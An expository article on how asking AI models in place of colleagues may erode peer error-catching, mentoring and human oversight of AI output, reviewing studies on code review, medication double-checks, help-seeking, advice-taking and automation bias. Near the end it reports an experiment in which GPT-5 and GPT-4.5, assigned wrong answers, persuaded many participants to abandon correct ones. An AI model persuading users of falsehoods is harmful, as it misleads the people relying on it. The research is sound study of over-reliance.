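# How workplace reliance on AI affects peer error-catching and human oversight

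## How colleagues catch each other's errors

Reliance on AI at work means asking an AI model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, the questions that staff once asked each other. This can save time, and the answers are often good, but colleagues who talk less about their work may catch fewer of each other's errors and teach each other less. That could in turn weaken the human oversight that organisations count on, which means people monitoring, judging and, where needed, correcting or stopping an AI system's output or actions. Someone who has never learned to spot a bad answer will do this badly. How much staff lose by asking a model depends first on what they used to get from each other.

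Suppose an accountant who is closing the books asks a colleague at the next desk whether a customer's deposit counts as revenue. The colleague asks whether the company has delivered anything yet. It hasn't, so the deposit is a liability, and the accountant removes it from revenue.

That half-minute exchange has three results, although the accountant only wanted an answer. It keeps an error out of the accounts. The accountant learns a rule and what to ask about the next deposit. Each also learns a little about what the other knows. The accountant has found someone who understands revenue rules, and the colleague has found out who is handling that customer and is unsure about deposits. Researchers call it "help-seeking" when a person goes to another for help with a work problem. It interrupts the person asked and may embarrass the person asking.

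### The kinds of second check

A second check happens when a person or system looks at work that another produced. It can be deliberate, as when a doctor asks another doctor for a second opinion, or almost accidental, as it was with the accountant's question. It can also happen without anyone asking, as when an engineer overhears two colleagues using last year's load figures and corrects them.

Other second checks are part of the procedure. In code review, programmers read a colleague's changes to a program, usually before those changes go into the shared version. In double reading, two radiologists interpret the same scan. A partner in a law firm reads a junior's draft before the client sees it, and on many hospital wards two nurses must confirm a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it.

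Formal checks such as code review are required by rules, while informal ones depend on someone choosing to ask a colleague or sitting close enough to overhear. If staff start taking their questions elsewhere, the informal checks can disappear even as code review continues unchanged. Informal checks are also hard to study because they leave no record, and hardly anyone counts the errors they prevent. Most of the available figures come from formal checks, so applying them to informal ones requires care.

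### What the Xerox technicians told each other

The richest evidence on informal talk comes from a study by Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, who followed the company's photocopier repair technicians in the 1980s. Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, drew on ethnographic work of this kind to argue that manuals, training programmes and job descriptions rarely match how people actually work. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells Orr's study at length.

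Xerox gave its technicians manuals with decision trees, which they used to choose the next test to run or the part to replace based on the result of the last test. The manuals didn't cover faults that emerged later, and the copiers kept developing new ones. So the technicians ate together whenever they could and told "war stories" over lunch about the strangest faults they had seen.

One of these stories concerned an upgrade to a copier called the 1075. The machine had four dicorotrons, parts that manage the electrical fields used for copying. A short in one of them used to burn out a circuit board. After Xerox improved the board, a short instead made the machine crash and display the error code E053, which meant a tripped circuit breaker and could have many causes. The manual's entry for E053 listed several components to replace, but not the dicorotrons. Two technicians looked for the fault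 for four hours, until they had run the machine to failure often enough for a second code, F066, to appear with the first. The entry for F066 pointed to the dicorotrons, one of which was dead. Replacing it fixed the copier. Technicians who heard the story at lunch could avoid the same long search.

The E053 story is only partly an example of tacit knowledge, though people often cite the Xerox case as one. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words and that others learn by working alongside them, whereas the E053 fix can be stated in a sentence. A better example is a technician whom Orr watched begin a service call by going through the bad copies in the customer's bin. From those copies, the technician worked out that the fault was different from the one the customer had reported. The technician could tell a newcomer to look in the bin, but learning to see what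 the bad copies have in common takes practice alongside someone who can already do it.

Talking also worked as a second check. Technicians made most of the hard diagnoses Orr observed by looking again at facts they already had, and Orr explained that a second technician "guarantees another perspective". A colleague can help without knowing more, as long as they have not yet settled on the same wrong idea.

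Xerox tried to write all this down in a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded problems, causes and solutions and experts validated the entries. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) compared the published accounts of Orr's technicians with those of Eureka and found that a good deal was missing from the latter: the improvised conversation, the history of the particular machine, and the handling of the particular customer. Cox does not deny that Eureka worked or that it saved Xerox a lot of money. The case seems to show that a written system can hold many of the useful answers colleagues give each other, but not that it replaces the rest of their conversation. Orr's study is an ethnography of one trade, and it explains how talk helped these technicians but does not measure how much worse they would have done without it.

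### Knowing whom to ask, and daring to

The technicians usually worked alone, so nobody knew what a colleague had solved unless that colleague told them. Technicians therefore built their reputations by telling war stories, and those reputations also helped others know whom to call about a given fault. Psychologists call a group's shared memory of who knows what transactive memory. In a team with good transactive memory, members do not all need to know everything, as long as each can find the person who knows what they need.

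Programmers build this sort of memory through code review. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes how review worked at Microsoft, though the study did not set out to measure transactive memory. The researchers watched one developer name two reviewers and then add the whole team's mailing list, just so that everyone would hear about the change. A tester, halfway through a review, noticed that a colleague had just built a feature the tester could use elsewhere. One manager valued review as a way of "grooming 'backup developers'" for code that only one or two experts understood.

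Knowing whom to ask doesn't help someone who is afraid to ask. Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can raise questions, concerns and their own mistakes without being humiliated or punished. The idea owes much to a result in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer drug errors, but across eight units, the detected error rate was higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit.

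Edmondson thought the good units did not actually make more mistakes. A detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked with staff about their own mistakes. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error came away feeling like a badly behaved two-year-old.

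A correlation across only eight units cannot establish Edmondson's reading by itself, but the warning about measurement still holds. If a company's reported errors fall after its staff start using AI, they may be making fewer errors or they may be noticing and mentioning fewer, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

### What code review finds

The value of having colleagues check each other's work depends on how many errors they catch. If a second person rarely finds anything, an organisation loses fairly little by doing without that check.

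Bacchelli and Bird compared what people wanted from code review with what happened in it. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. In both survey groups, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for review, but only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects. Another 29% proposed improvements unrelated to correctness, such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts.

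Most of the defects that reviewers raised were small. Of the 78 comments, 65 dealt with minor logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only five with security. One senior developer had seen many reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed a security problem. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that teams take a risk when they rely on review for quality assurance.

These figures give the share of comments that concern defects, not the share of defects that reviewers find. If the code had few defects to begin with, 14% might be a good result. The comments also don't show what programmers do differently because they expect someone to read their code. One manager thought that having to explain code to peers raised its standard, and that this mattered more than the outcome of the review. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often review fails, but better evidence of why it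 fails.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to reviewers' difficulty in understanding what a change was for. Questions and answers about a change's purpose were the second most common group of comments. In the survey, 91% of programmers agreed that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% agreed that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. Reviewers who don't know the files comment on formatting instead. Bacchelli and Bird add that when the person who wrote a change is the only expert on it, nobody else can review it properly.

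The evidence that review teaches programmers is weaker, because this study didn't test whether they learn from it. All but one of the interviewees brought up learning as a reason for review without being asked about it, and they said that both author and reviewer learn. But only 8% of surveyed programmers put knowledge transfer first, and just 12 of the 570 comments pointed the author to something to read. Much of what a reviewer learns by reading a colleague's code would never appear in a comment, though.

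### What a second nurse catches

Hospital studies come closer to measuring a detection rate, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was nearly 30% lower with double-checking, but this meant only one fewer error in about 1,160 doses, and the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

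A later systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), covers thirteen studies, three of which the reviewers rated as good. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None of the thirteen looked at harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to prefer checks by two nurses to checks by one.

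"Double check" can mean different things. In an independent check, each nurse works through the details alone. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by reading out the dose, and the second nurse then tends to see what the first one saw. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why nurses skip the procedure or do it less thoroughly. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and the feeling that a given medicine is low-risk. Each nurse may also rely on the other, and a junior may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. Two signatures are therefore weak evidence that both nurses checked.

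Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can plant errors and watch whether people catch them. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which pairs of nurses caught errors much more often than single nurses did. Pairs caught a wrong vial 100% of the time, compared with 54% for single nurses. They caught a dosing error only 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single nurses.

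The most informative test so far is the randomised trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026. In simulated sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check, and had 640 chances to detect an error. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. The gain was smaller than it would be if the two checkers missed errors independently of each other. Double checking took about five extra minutes per set of medicines.

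The gain was very uneven:

| Nurses | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

For nurses early in their careers, the second check produced no significant improvement. The researchers found signs of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when somebody else shares the task. These nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Experienced nurses did better than the juniors when checking in pairs, but no better when checking alone.

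A careful second check by a colleague catches some errors that would otherwise get through, but a perfunctory one may catch almost none. These are formal checks, which people do because they have to. Informal checks could be better targeted, because someone who asks a colleague a question already suspects a problem and has picked a person who might know the answer. This is a guess, and no one seems to have measured it.

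### From fewer questions to weaker oversight

The worry about AI at work rests on a causal chain that starts with the accountant's question and ends with people who cannot tell when a model is wrong. No study has followed the whole chain in one workplace, and each link needs its own evidence. For example, staff might ask each other less but still learn plenty from the model, which would break the chain in the middle.

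1. **Fewer questions:** staff who can ask a model take fewer problems to colleagues.
2. **Fewer second checks:** as a result, fewer colleagues see a piece of work before it goes out.
3. **Less teaching:** people pick up less know-how from one another on the job.
4. **Weaker skill:** they become worse at doing the work without AI, or never become good at it.
5. **Weaker oversight:** they then miss more of the errors in what an AI system produces.

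## Why questions move from colleagues to a model

People kept some questions to themselves long before they could ask a model. Asking a colleague takes a little courage and some of the colleague's time, so people weigh these drawbacks against what they might gain from an answer. Psychologists call this the help-seeker's dilemma. A model answers at once and in private, which reduces most of these drawbacks, so colleagues probably ask each other less than before.

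### What it costs to ask a colleague

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the dilemma of whether to ask a colleague for help. A good answer can improve someone's work and save them hours of searching, but they have to find a colleague who is free and explain the problem. They also risk their standing, because asking means admitting that they couldn't manage alone, and differences in status and power make that admission harder. Afterwards they may feel they owe the colleague a favour.

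People may overestimate how much asking for help risks their standing. Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, whom Chow and colleagues cite in their review, found in 2015 that asking for advice can make a person look more competent. But people decide whether to ask based on what they fear will happen, and they have less to fear where everyone asks. An older study in the same review found that a workplace's norms about helping had a stronger influence on whether employees asked for help than the task or the employee's self-esteem did.

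Answering questions also burdens the colleague. Researchers use the term "collaborative overload" for the exhaustion and overwork that can follow when people spend too much of their time helping others. When someone asks a model instead, the colleague can keep working without interruption. An assessment of the shift should include this benefit along with whatever the two of them lose.

### How a model changes the choice

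The most obvious change is that people save time. Neil Ripley, a communications executive quoted in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier*, likes Google's Gemini because it is always available and he doesn't have to work around time zones.

Ripley also likes that Gemini "won't judge me or gossip" when he asks something dumb or at the last minute. Asking the model doesn't put his standing at risk, since no colleague learns that he asked. Chow and colleagues mention an early study in which employees sought help sooner when a computer system gave them more anonymity, and a private chat with a model is highly anonymous. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which workers were seventeen times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. The survey appears to come from Adobe, which sells AI tools.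 A comparison with peers would be more useful, since a manager is about the most awkward person to ask an obvious question.

An employee who asks a model for help also doesn't owe it a favour. In another study that Chow and colleagues review, Zhai and Qu found that employees who sought help from AI felt less indebted and more autonomous than those who asked a colleague, and that these feelings led them to seek more help from AI later.

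The benefit of asking a colleague shrinks too, because someone who already has a model's answer gains only what the colleague can add to it. If they trust that answer, this may seem like very little, and they may not ask even if they respect the colleague as much as ever. Yu and colleagues, also in the review, surveyed service staff in China and found that those who worked more with AI sought less help from others, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed to do the job. Colleagues also offer encouragement, and a model may supply some of that as well. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which professionals working with AI reported more positive emotions.

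Asking a colleague may also become socially riskier than it was. Thomas Weinandy, an economist, told Axios that AI is becoming "the new Google" and admitted to feeling a little annoyed when someone asks a simple question that a quick search could have answered. People who expect that reaction will keep quiet. Someone who wants a colleague to look over an AI-assisted draft may have to admit how they wrote it, and several studies in the review by Chow and colleagues found that people rate co-workers who use AI as lazier or less competent. If norms matter as much as the older research suggests, asking could look odder as fewer people do it, which would discourage it further, though this is conjecture.

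### An experiment on what people would do

Chow and colleagues also tested whether working with AI makes people less inclined to turn to a colleague afterwards. They recruited 248 knowledge workers in the United States, who read short scenarios, known as vignettes, and rated what they would do in each. The participant was always preparing part of a presentation due that day, while a colleague (Sam, in some versions) worked on another part. The task was one of four:

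- **Brainstorming:** coming up with ideas for new products.
- **Proofing:** improving a draft.
- **Search:** finding out what competitors had recently launched.
- **Reassurance:** settling a doubt about whether one's own view of a past project was reasonable.

The participant had used an AI assistant in 32 of the 36 scenarios and worked without AI in the other four. The researchers varied whether the assistant helped with the task or did it for the participant, whether it could draw on the company's internal documents, and whether colleagues could see the conversation. Nearly all participants rated two scenarios without AI and eight with it, which gave 2,444 usable evaluations. For each scenario, the researchers averaged three answers, each on a five-point scale, about whether the participant would value, seek, and use Sam's feedback.

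On average the score was 0.24 points lower when the participant had used AI. That is the fall one would see if about one person in four moved down a full point and nobody else moved at all. It differed a good deal by task:

| Task | Change in help-seeking score with AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 | Yes |
| Proofing | −0.26 | Yes |
| Reassurance | −0.17 | No |
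| Search | −0.12 | No |

The results for reassurance and search do not rule out a small effect of AI. Only 475 of the evaluations, roughly 120 for each task, concerned work without AI, so the experiment could easily have missed one.

Participants' comments fit the idea that a colleague can add less once the model has answered. One still valued colleagues' help but wrote, "I would, however, need it less". Another expected better ideas from the AI than from co-workers. Chow and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell when a list of ideas is good enough, so people may stop searching early when they get a polished one. They also wonder whether people used to a model that always answers will lose patience with a colleague who says "I don't know", although that reply can be a useful sign that the question needs more thought.

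Among the ways of using AI, private and visible use differed most. Help-seeking scores were 0.31 points lower when only the participant could see the conversation than when colleagues could too. Because half of the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, the two results together imply that private use lowered the score by about 0.4 points compared with working without AI, and visible use by only about 0.1. This rough calculation combines two separate statistical models, but it suggests that privacy accounts for much of the fall. Participants said that with a shared conversation they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch, and Sam could see they had already tried. Making AI use visible might therefore be a remedy, if people are willing to work that way.

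It made no significant difference whether the assistant helped with the task or did it for the participant, or whether it knew the company's documents. Junior staff gave scores about half a point lower than managers did in the AI scenarios, and Chow and colleagues describe juniors' relationships with coworkers as more vulnerable. But the comparison includes only 21 managers and no scenarios without AI, so juniors may have been less inclined to ask regardless of AI.

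The main limitation is that the experiment measured intentions. It is easy to say that you would seek Sam's feedback, and the people who said so might not have asked a real colleague. The score also combines asking for feedback with valuing and using it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that people would ask less often. Participants saw scenarios with and without AI one after another, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The researchers also admitted only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. The results therefore describe the staff most likely to change their habits, and sceptics may change theirs very little.

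### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 (Anthropic, 2025). One of the more prominent themes was that employees now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that "80-90%" of their questions now went to Claude. Another said they depended on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial and still took it to them.

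The first of these estimates may not mean that colleagues got fewer questions, because the same employee was asking far more than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If they now ask fifty and take 80% of them to Claude, their colleagues still get ten. Anthropic did not count the questions, so the actual change is unknown. About half of the staff reported that the way their team worked together hadn't changed. One engineer was still meeting people, sharing context and choosing directions with them.

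Others noticed a loss. Some disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" as the standard response to a question. This suggests that the norm about asking had already shifted in parts of the company. Another person, though, was relieved not to feel bad about taking a colleague's time.

Several people raised the effect on mentoring. Claude can provide much of the coaching that junior staff used to get from senior engineers. One senior engineer found it sad that juniors came to them with questions less often, but added that juniors "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". This is one engineer's impression and doesn't establish whether juniors learn more this way.

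Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff are not typical office workers. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from people who answered a post in the company's internal chat channels. The other 64 came from the 207 people whom the researchers messaged directly, a response rate of 31%. The interviewees were the first 53 who replied. People with strong feelings about Claude, positive or negative, were probably more likely to take part. The answers weren't anonymous, so employees may have described their employer's product more favorably than they would have in private. This bias would tend to hide complaints about lost contact with colleagues, but it might also lead people to exaggerate how much they use Claude. The best models available to staff at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and newer models can answer more of the questions that people still took to colleagues then.

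### Newcomers who are afraid to ask

The accounts from Anthropic don't show which people stop asking colleagues. Helen Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a relevant study, in which four researchers repeatedly surveyed more than 400 people who had been in their jobs for less than six months. New employees have many questions and don't yet have a reputation that would protect them if they asked a foolish one.

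The researchers found that newcomers who mainly wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, since a question can show initiative. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI. Help from AI was linked to finishing work faster, while help from colleagues was linked to closer social bonds and a stronger sense of belonging.

Zhao gives no effect sizes, and a survey of this kind cannot establish that fear of looking incompetent caused anyone to choose AI, but the help-seeker's dilemma would predict this pattern. The pattern is also a problem for error-catching, because colleagues are least likely to hear questions from the newcomers most anxious to hide what they don't know. A private answer is an improvement if such a newcomer would otherwise have asked nobody and got stuck. But a manager could notice that someone was stuck, and may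 not notice that someone is working from a chatbot's advice.

### What happened to contact between colleagues

If staff ask each other fewer questions, the change might leave some trace in workplace software records. Several research teams have studied such records or run experiments inside companies, and their results conflict.

The largest experiment, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found little change in how much workers communicated. It randomly assigned half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Over six months, people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. Yet they replied to about as many email threads as they otherwise would have, and they spent no less time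 in meetings.

This is good evidence that the early Copilot did not cut people off from each other, but weaker evidence about whether they asked each other fewer questions. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, and a count of threads that people replied to misses questions they never sent. A typical participant had only one close colleague with access to Copilot, so a team's habits had little chance to shift. The experiment ended in October 2024, when fewer people were used to asking a model first. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

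*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found a large drop in contact among programmers on GitHub, a site where people develop software together. GitHub used a secret ranking of open-source projects and gave developers who maintained the top ones free access to GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. Developers just inside the cut-off should closely resemble those just outside it, so the researchers could treat the difference between the two groups as the effect of free access.

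Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of eligible developers' activity, while project management, which here includes discussing problems and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points. Eligible developers also asked others for reviews less often and worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, against a baseline of 22. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interprets the results as developers turning to Copilot instead of their peers when they ran into problems.

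Developers with Copilot may have asked their peers fewer questions, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not observe any questions. Much of the fall in the number of peers came from developers moving to smaller projects, where there are fewer people to ask. The size of the fall is also hard to believe. Being eligible raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points. If Copilot alone explained an average loss of 17 peers, each additional user would have had to lose around 280. Some other difference between projects on either side of the cut-off, or a few enormous projects, might explain part of the fall. The study is some evidence that programmers with an AI tool work more on their own, but its 79% fall in peers can't be used to estimate how many fewer questions they ask.

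*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The researchers gave some of the teams, chosen at random, an AI assistant with access to the firm's own knowledge. After three months, employees with the assistant had more connections in the firm's networks and exchanged knowledge more often than those without it. The researchers had expected this because they thought an assistant would save time that people could spend with each other and would make each person more worth asking. Specialists gained more as sources of knowledge than generalists did.

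This is the strongest evidence against the first link in the chain. The experiment was randomised, took place in an ordinary company, and measured exchanges of knowledge, which are closer to help-seeking than meetings or email threads are. Still, greater centrality doesn't rule out that, in the same three months, two colleagues talked more about new projects but stopped asking each other the small questions that used to reveal mistakes.

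Activity logs also suggest more contact, but they are much weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells employee-tracking software, of 10,584 workers in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104% and time on chat and messaging by 145%. The reported figures include no comparison group. Time also rose in every category of work, by between 27% and 346%, so it seems likely that these workers had become busier or that the software was recording more of their day.

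Surveys have the opposite weakness. They cover workers' questions directly but depend on memory, and the companies that run them often have something to sell. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a survey of more than 22,000 employees by MyIQ, which offers intelligence tests and cognitive training and so may profit from worries about people's thinking. Of those who regularly used AI, 74% said they took questions to a chatbot that they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% of workers said they sought second opinions from colleagues less often. MyIQ cautions that the findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work. Intelligent CXO reports a lower figure from a survey that seems to come from the Adaptavist Group, a workplace software company, in which 32% of workers said they spoke to colleagues less since they began using generative AI.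 The two surveys used different questions, and the answers could not be checked against what people had actually done.

The field evidence as a whole doesn't point to a general fall in contact between colleagues. But people may be asking each other for less help even though they talk as much as ever. Anthropic's interviews and the vignette experiment suggest this narrower change, which could not be seen in any of the company data.

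### Whether only routine questions move

Many people would see nothing wrong with this narrower change. They think colleagues still handle the hard questions and have more time for them because a model takes the routine ones. Edwige Sacco, head of workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, told Axios she had seen no data showing that people interact less on "the things that matter". The Anthropic employee who still took the crucial 20% to the team would probably agree.

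If this is right, questions with a findable answer should move first and furthest, while colleagues should get about as many difficult problems as before. The vignette experiment fits this prediction badly. Interest in a colleague's help fell least for search, the most routine of the four tasks, and most for brainstorming, where nobody can look up the right answer. This may be partly because interest in a colleague's help with search was lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall. Interest in a colleague's reassurance did hold up fairly well, and one participant explained that a colleague who had been through the same project could add context that an AI could not.

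So people may be choosing between a model and a colleague based on whether the model's answer feels good enough, rather than on how hard the question is. That choice also shifts as models improve. Many staff in Anthropic's study called the boundary of what they would hand over to Claude a "moving target".

A second problem would remain even if people took only their routine questions to a model. The person asking decides which questions are routine, and the same misunderstanding that leads to a mistake may affect that decision. Suppose an analyst wants to know how to delete the blank rows in a spreadsheet of customers' spending. The question seems routine, and a model can answer it in a few seconds. A colleague who has used the file before might reply that the blank rows are customers who bought nothing this year, and that deleting them will make average spending look higher than it is. The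 analyst didn't suspect a problem, so they would never have asked for a second check.

A model could also catch this if it prompted the analyst to find out why the rows are blank, or if it had access to the company's files and found the explanation there. But it depends on what it can read and what the analyst mentions, and the analyst won't mention a fact they don't know is important. One engineer at Anthropic said they had a lot of "intrinsic information" about how the team's code worked that Claude would not have by default. Colleagues already have such information and bring it up without being asked.

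Most routine questions don't expose a mistake, and a colleague in a hurry will just explain how to delete the rows. No study described here measured how often routine questions reveal an unsuspected error. Even a low rate could matter because people ask so many of these questions. Suppose each person on a team of ten asked colleagues five fewer questions a week. If one question in 100 exposed a mistake, the team would catch one fewer mistake every two weeks. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would catch one fewer about every four years, and the time saved would be worth far more than catching that mistake.

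## How much weight people give to a model's advice

Someone who asks a model instead of a colleague still has to decide how far to trust the answer. An analyst who pastes the reply straight into a report will catch none of its mistakes, including some they would have caught by treating it as one opinion. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people use advice, at first from other people and statistical formulas, and now also from chatbots.

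### Measuring trust in advice

In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the participant moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a project to take 100 days, a model estimates 160, and the manager settles on 145. The manager has moved 45 days out of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if the manager had ignored the advice and 1 if the manager had adopted it outright.

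The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should move halfway toward the other's estimate, because averaging cancels some of the error. More generally, if the errors are independent and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the adviser's. For example, if a person's errors are typically twice as large as a model's, the person's average squared error is four times as large, and the best weight is 0.8. Even a much more accurate adviser should get a weight below 1 unless the person's own estimate adds no information.

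People usually give advice from others too little weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the typical weight at 0.30 to 0.35, meaning that people move about a third of the way from their first estimate to the adviser's. Calculating this weight requires numerical estimates, so when a question has only a few possible answers, researchers instead count how often people switch to the adviser's answer.

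### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Logg and colleagues tested whether people give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged those guesses. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to earlier participants.

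Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. It also appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (a weight of 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for a person) and when they guessed how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). On average, 119 academics asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to give more weight to advice from a person.

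In the last experiment, 70 professionals in US national security and 301 lay people made four estimates, including the probability that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than lay people's.

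An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict all this. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned the true answer after each one. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, and those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Choosing the human's forecasts tended to lower their bonus, because the human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

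Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing the human make mistakes did not reliably lower their confidence in the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms a human.

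Most of the conflict comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm fail. Nobody in the experiments on appreciation had seen this. Logg and colleagues note that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it to the human or were indifferent.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

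The kind of task probably matters too, though the evidence is less consistent. Older studies found that people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and preferred a doctor's advice about an operation to a computer's. Yet algorithm appreciation held for songs and romance. One explanation is that a song's chart position has a right answer, while only the person hearing a joke can judge whether they enjoy it. The doctor was also an expert, whereas the human advisers in Logg's experiments were strangers with no special knowledge.

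People who ask a chatbot a question at work are often in the position of Logg's participants, because they get an answer without any record of the chatbot's past mistakes. But their alternative is a colleague whose strengths they know, and neither set of experiments included one.

### When the adviser can argue

The algorithms in those experiments produced a number, while a chatbot can also explain its advice, answer objections and try again to persuade someone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with human advisers in text conversations of up to five minutes. After participants had answered questions on physics, logic and probability, the researchers gave each adviser an answer to argue for, which was sometimes wrong.

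Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In that case, GPT-5 persuaded participants 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for a wrong one, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. The model's advantage was larger for wrong answers, although this difference could be due to chance. When human advisers had to defend a wrong answer that they had themselves rejected earlier, they succeeded only 26% of the time, perhaps because their doubts showed.

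The human advisers in this comparison were strangers recruited online who might know no more than the person they were advising, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. A competent colleague's advice would carry more weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about as much either way. People who are unsure may follow any adviser who seems knowledgeable, and a colleague's confident mistake can spread too.

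Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. GPT-4.5 argued either for the right answer on all four initial questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On a fifth question, it always argued against an answthat the participant had got right and felt very sure of (average confidence was 95%). The table shows how often GPT-4.5 persuaded participants to give up their correct answer.

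| Model's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answers became much more wary of the bad adviser. The others did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. This fits older work on algorithm aversion, in which people lose trust in an adviser after seeing its errors. Many workplace errors surface months later, or in a form that nobody traces to a chatbot's answer.

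### Acting on errors and overlooking what the system missed

Automation bias means accepting a system's wrong output (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance by saying that people have limited attention and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling.

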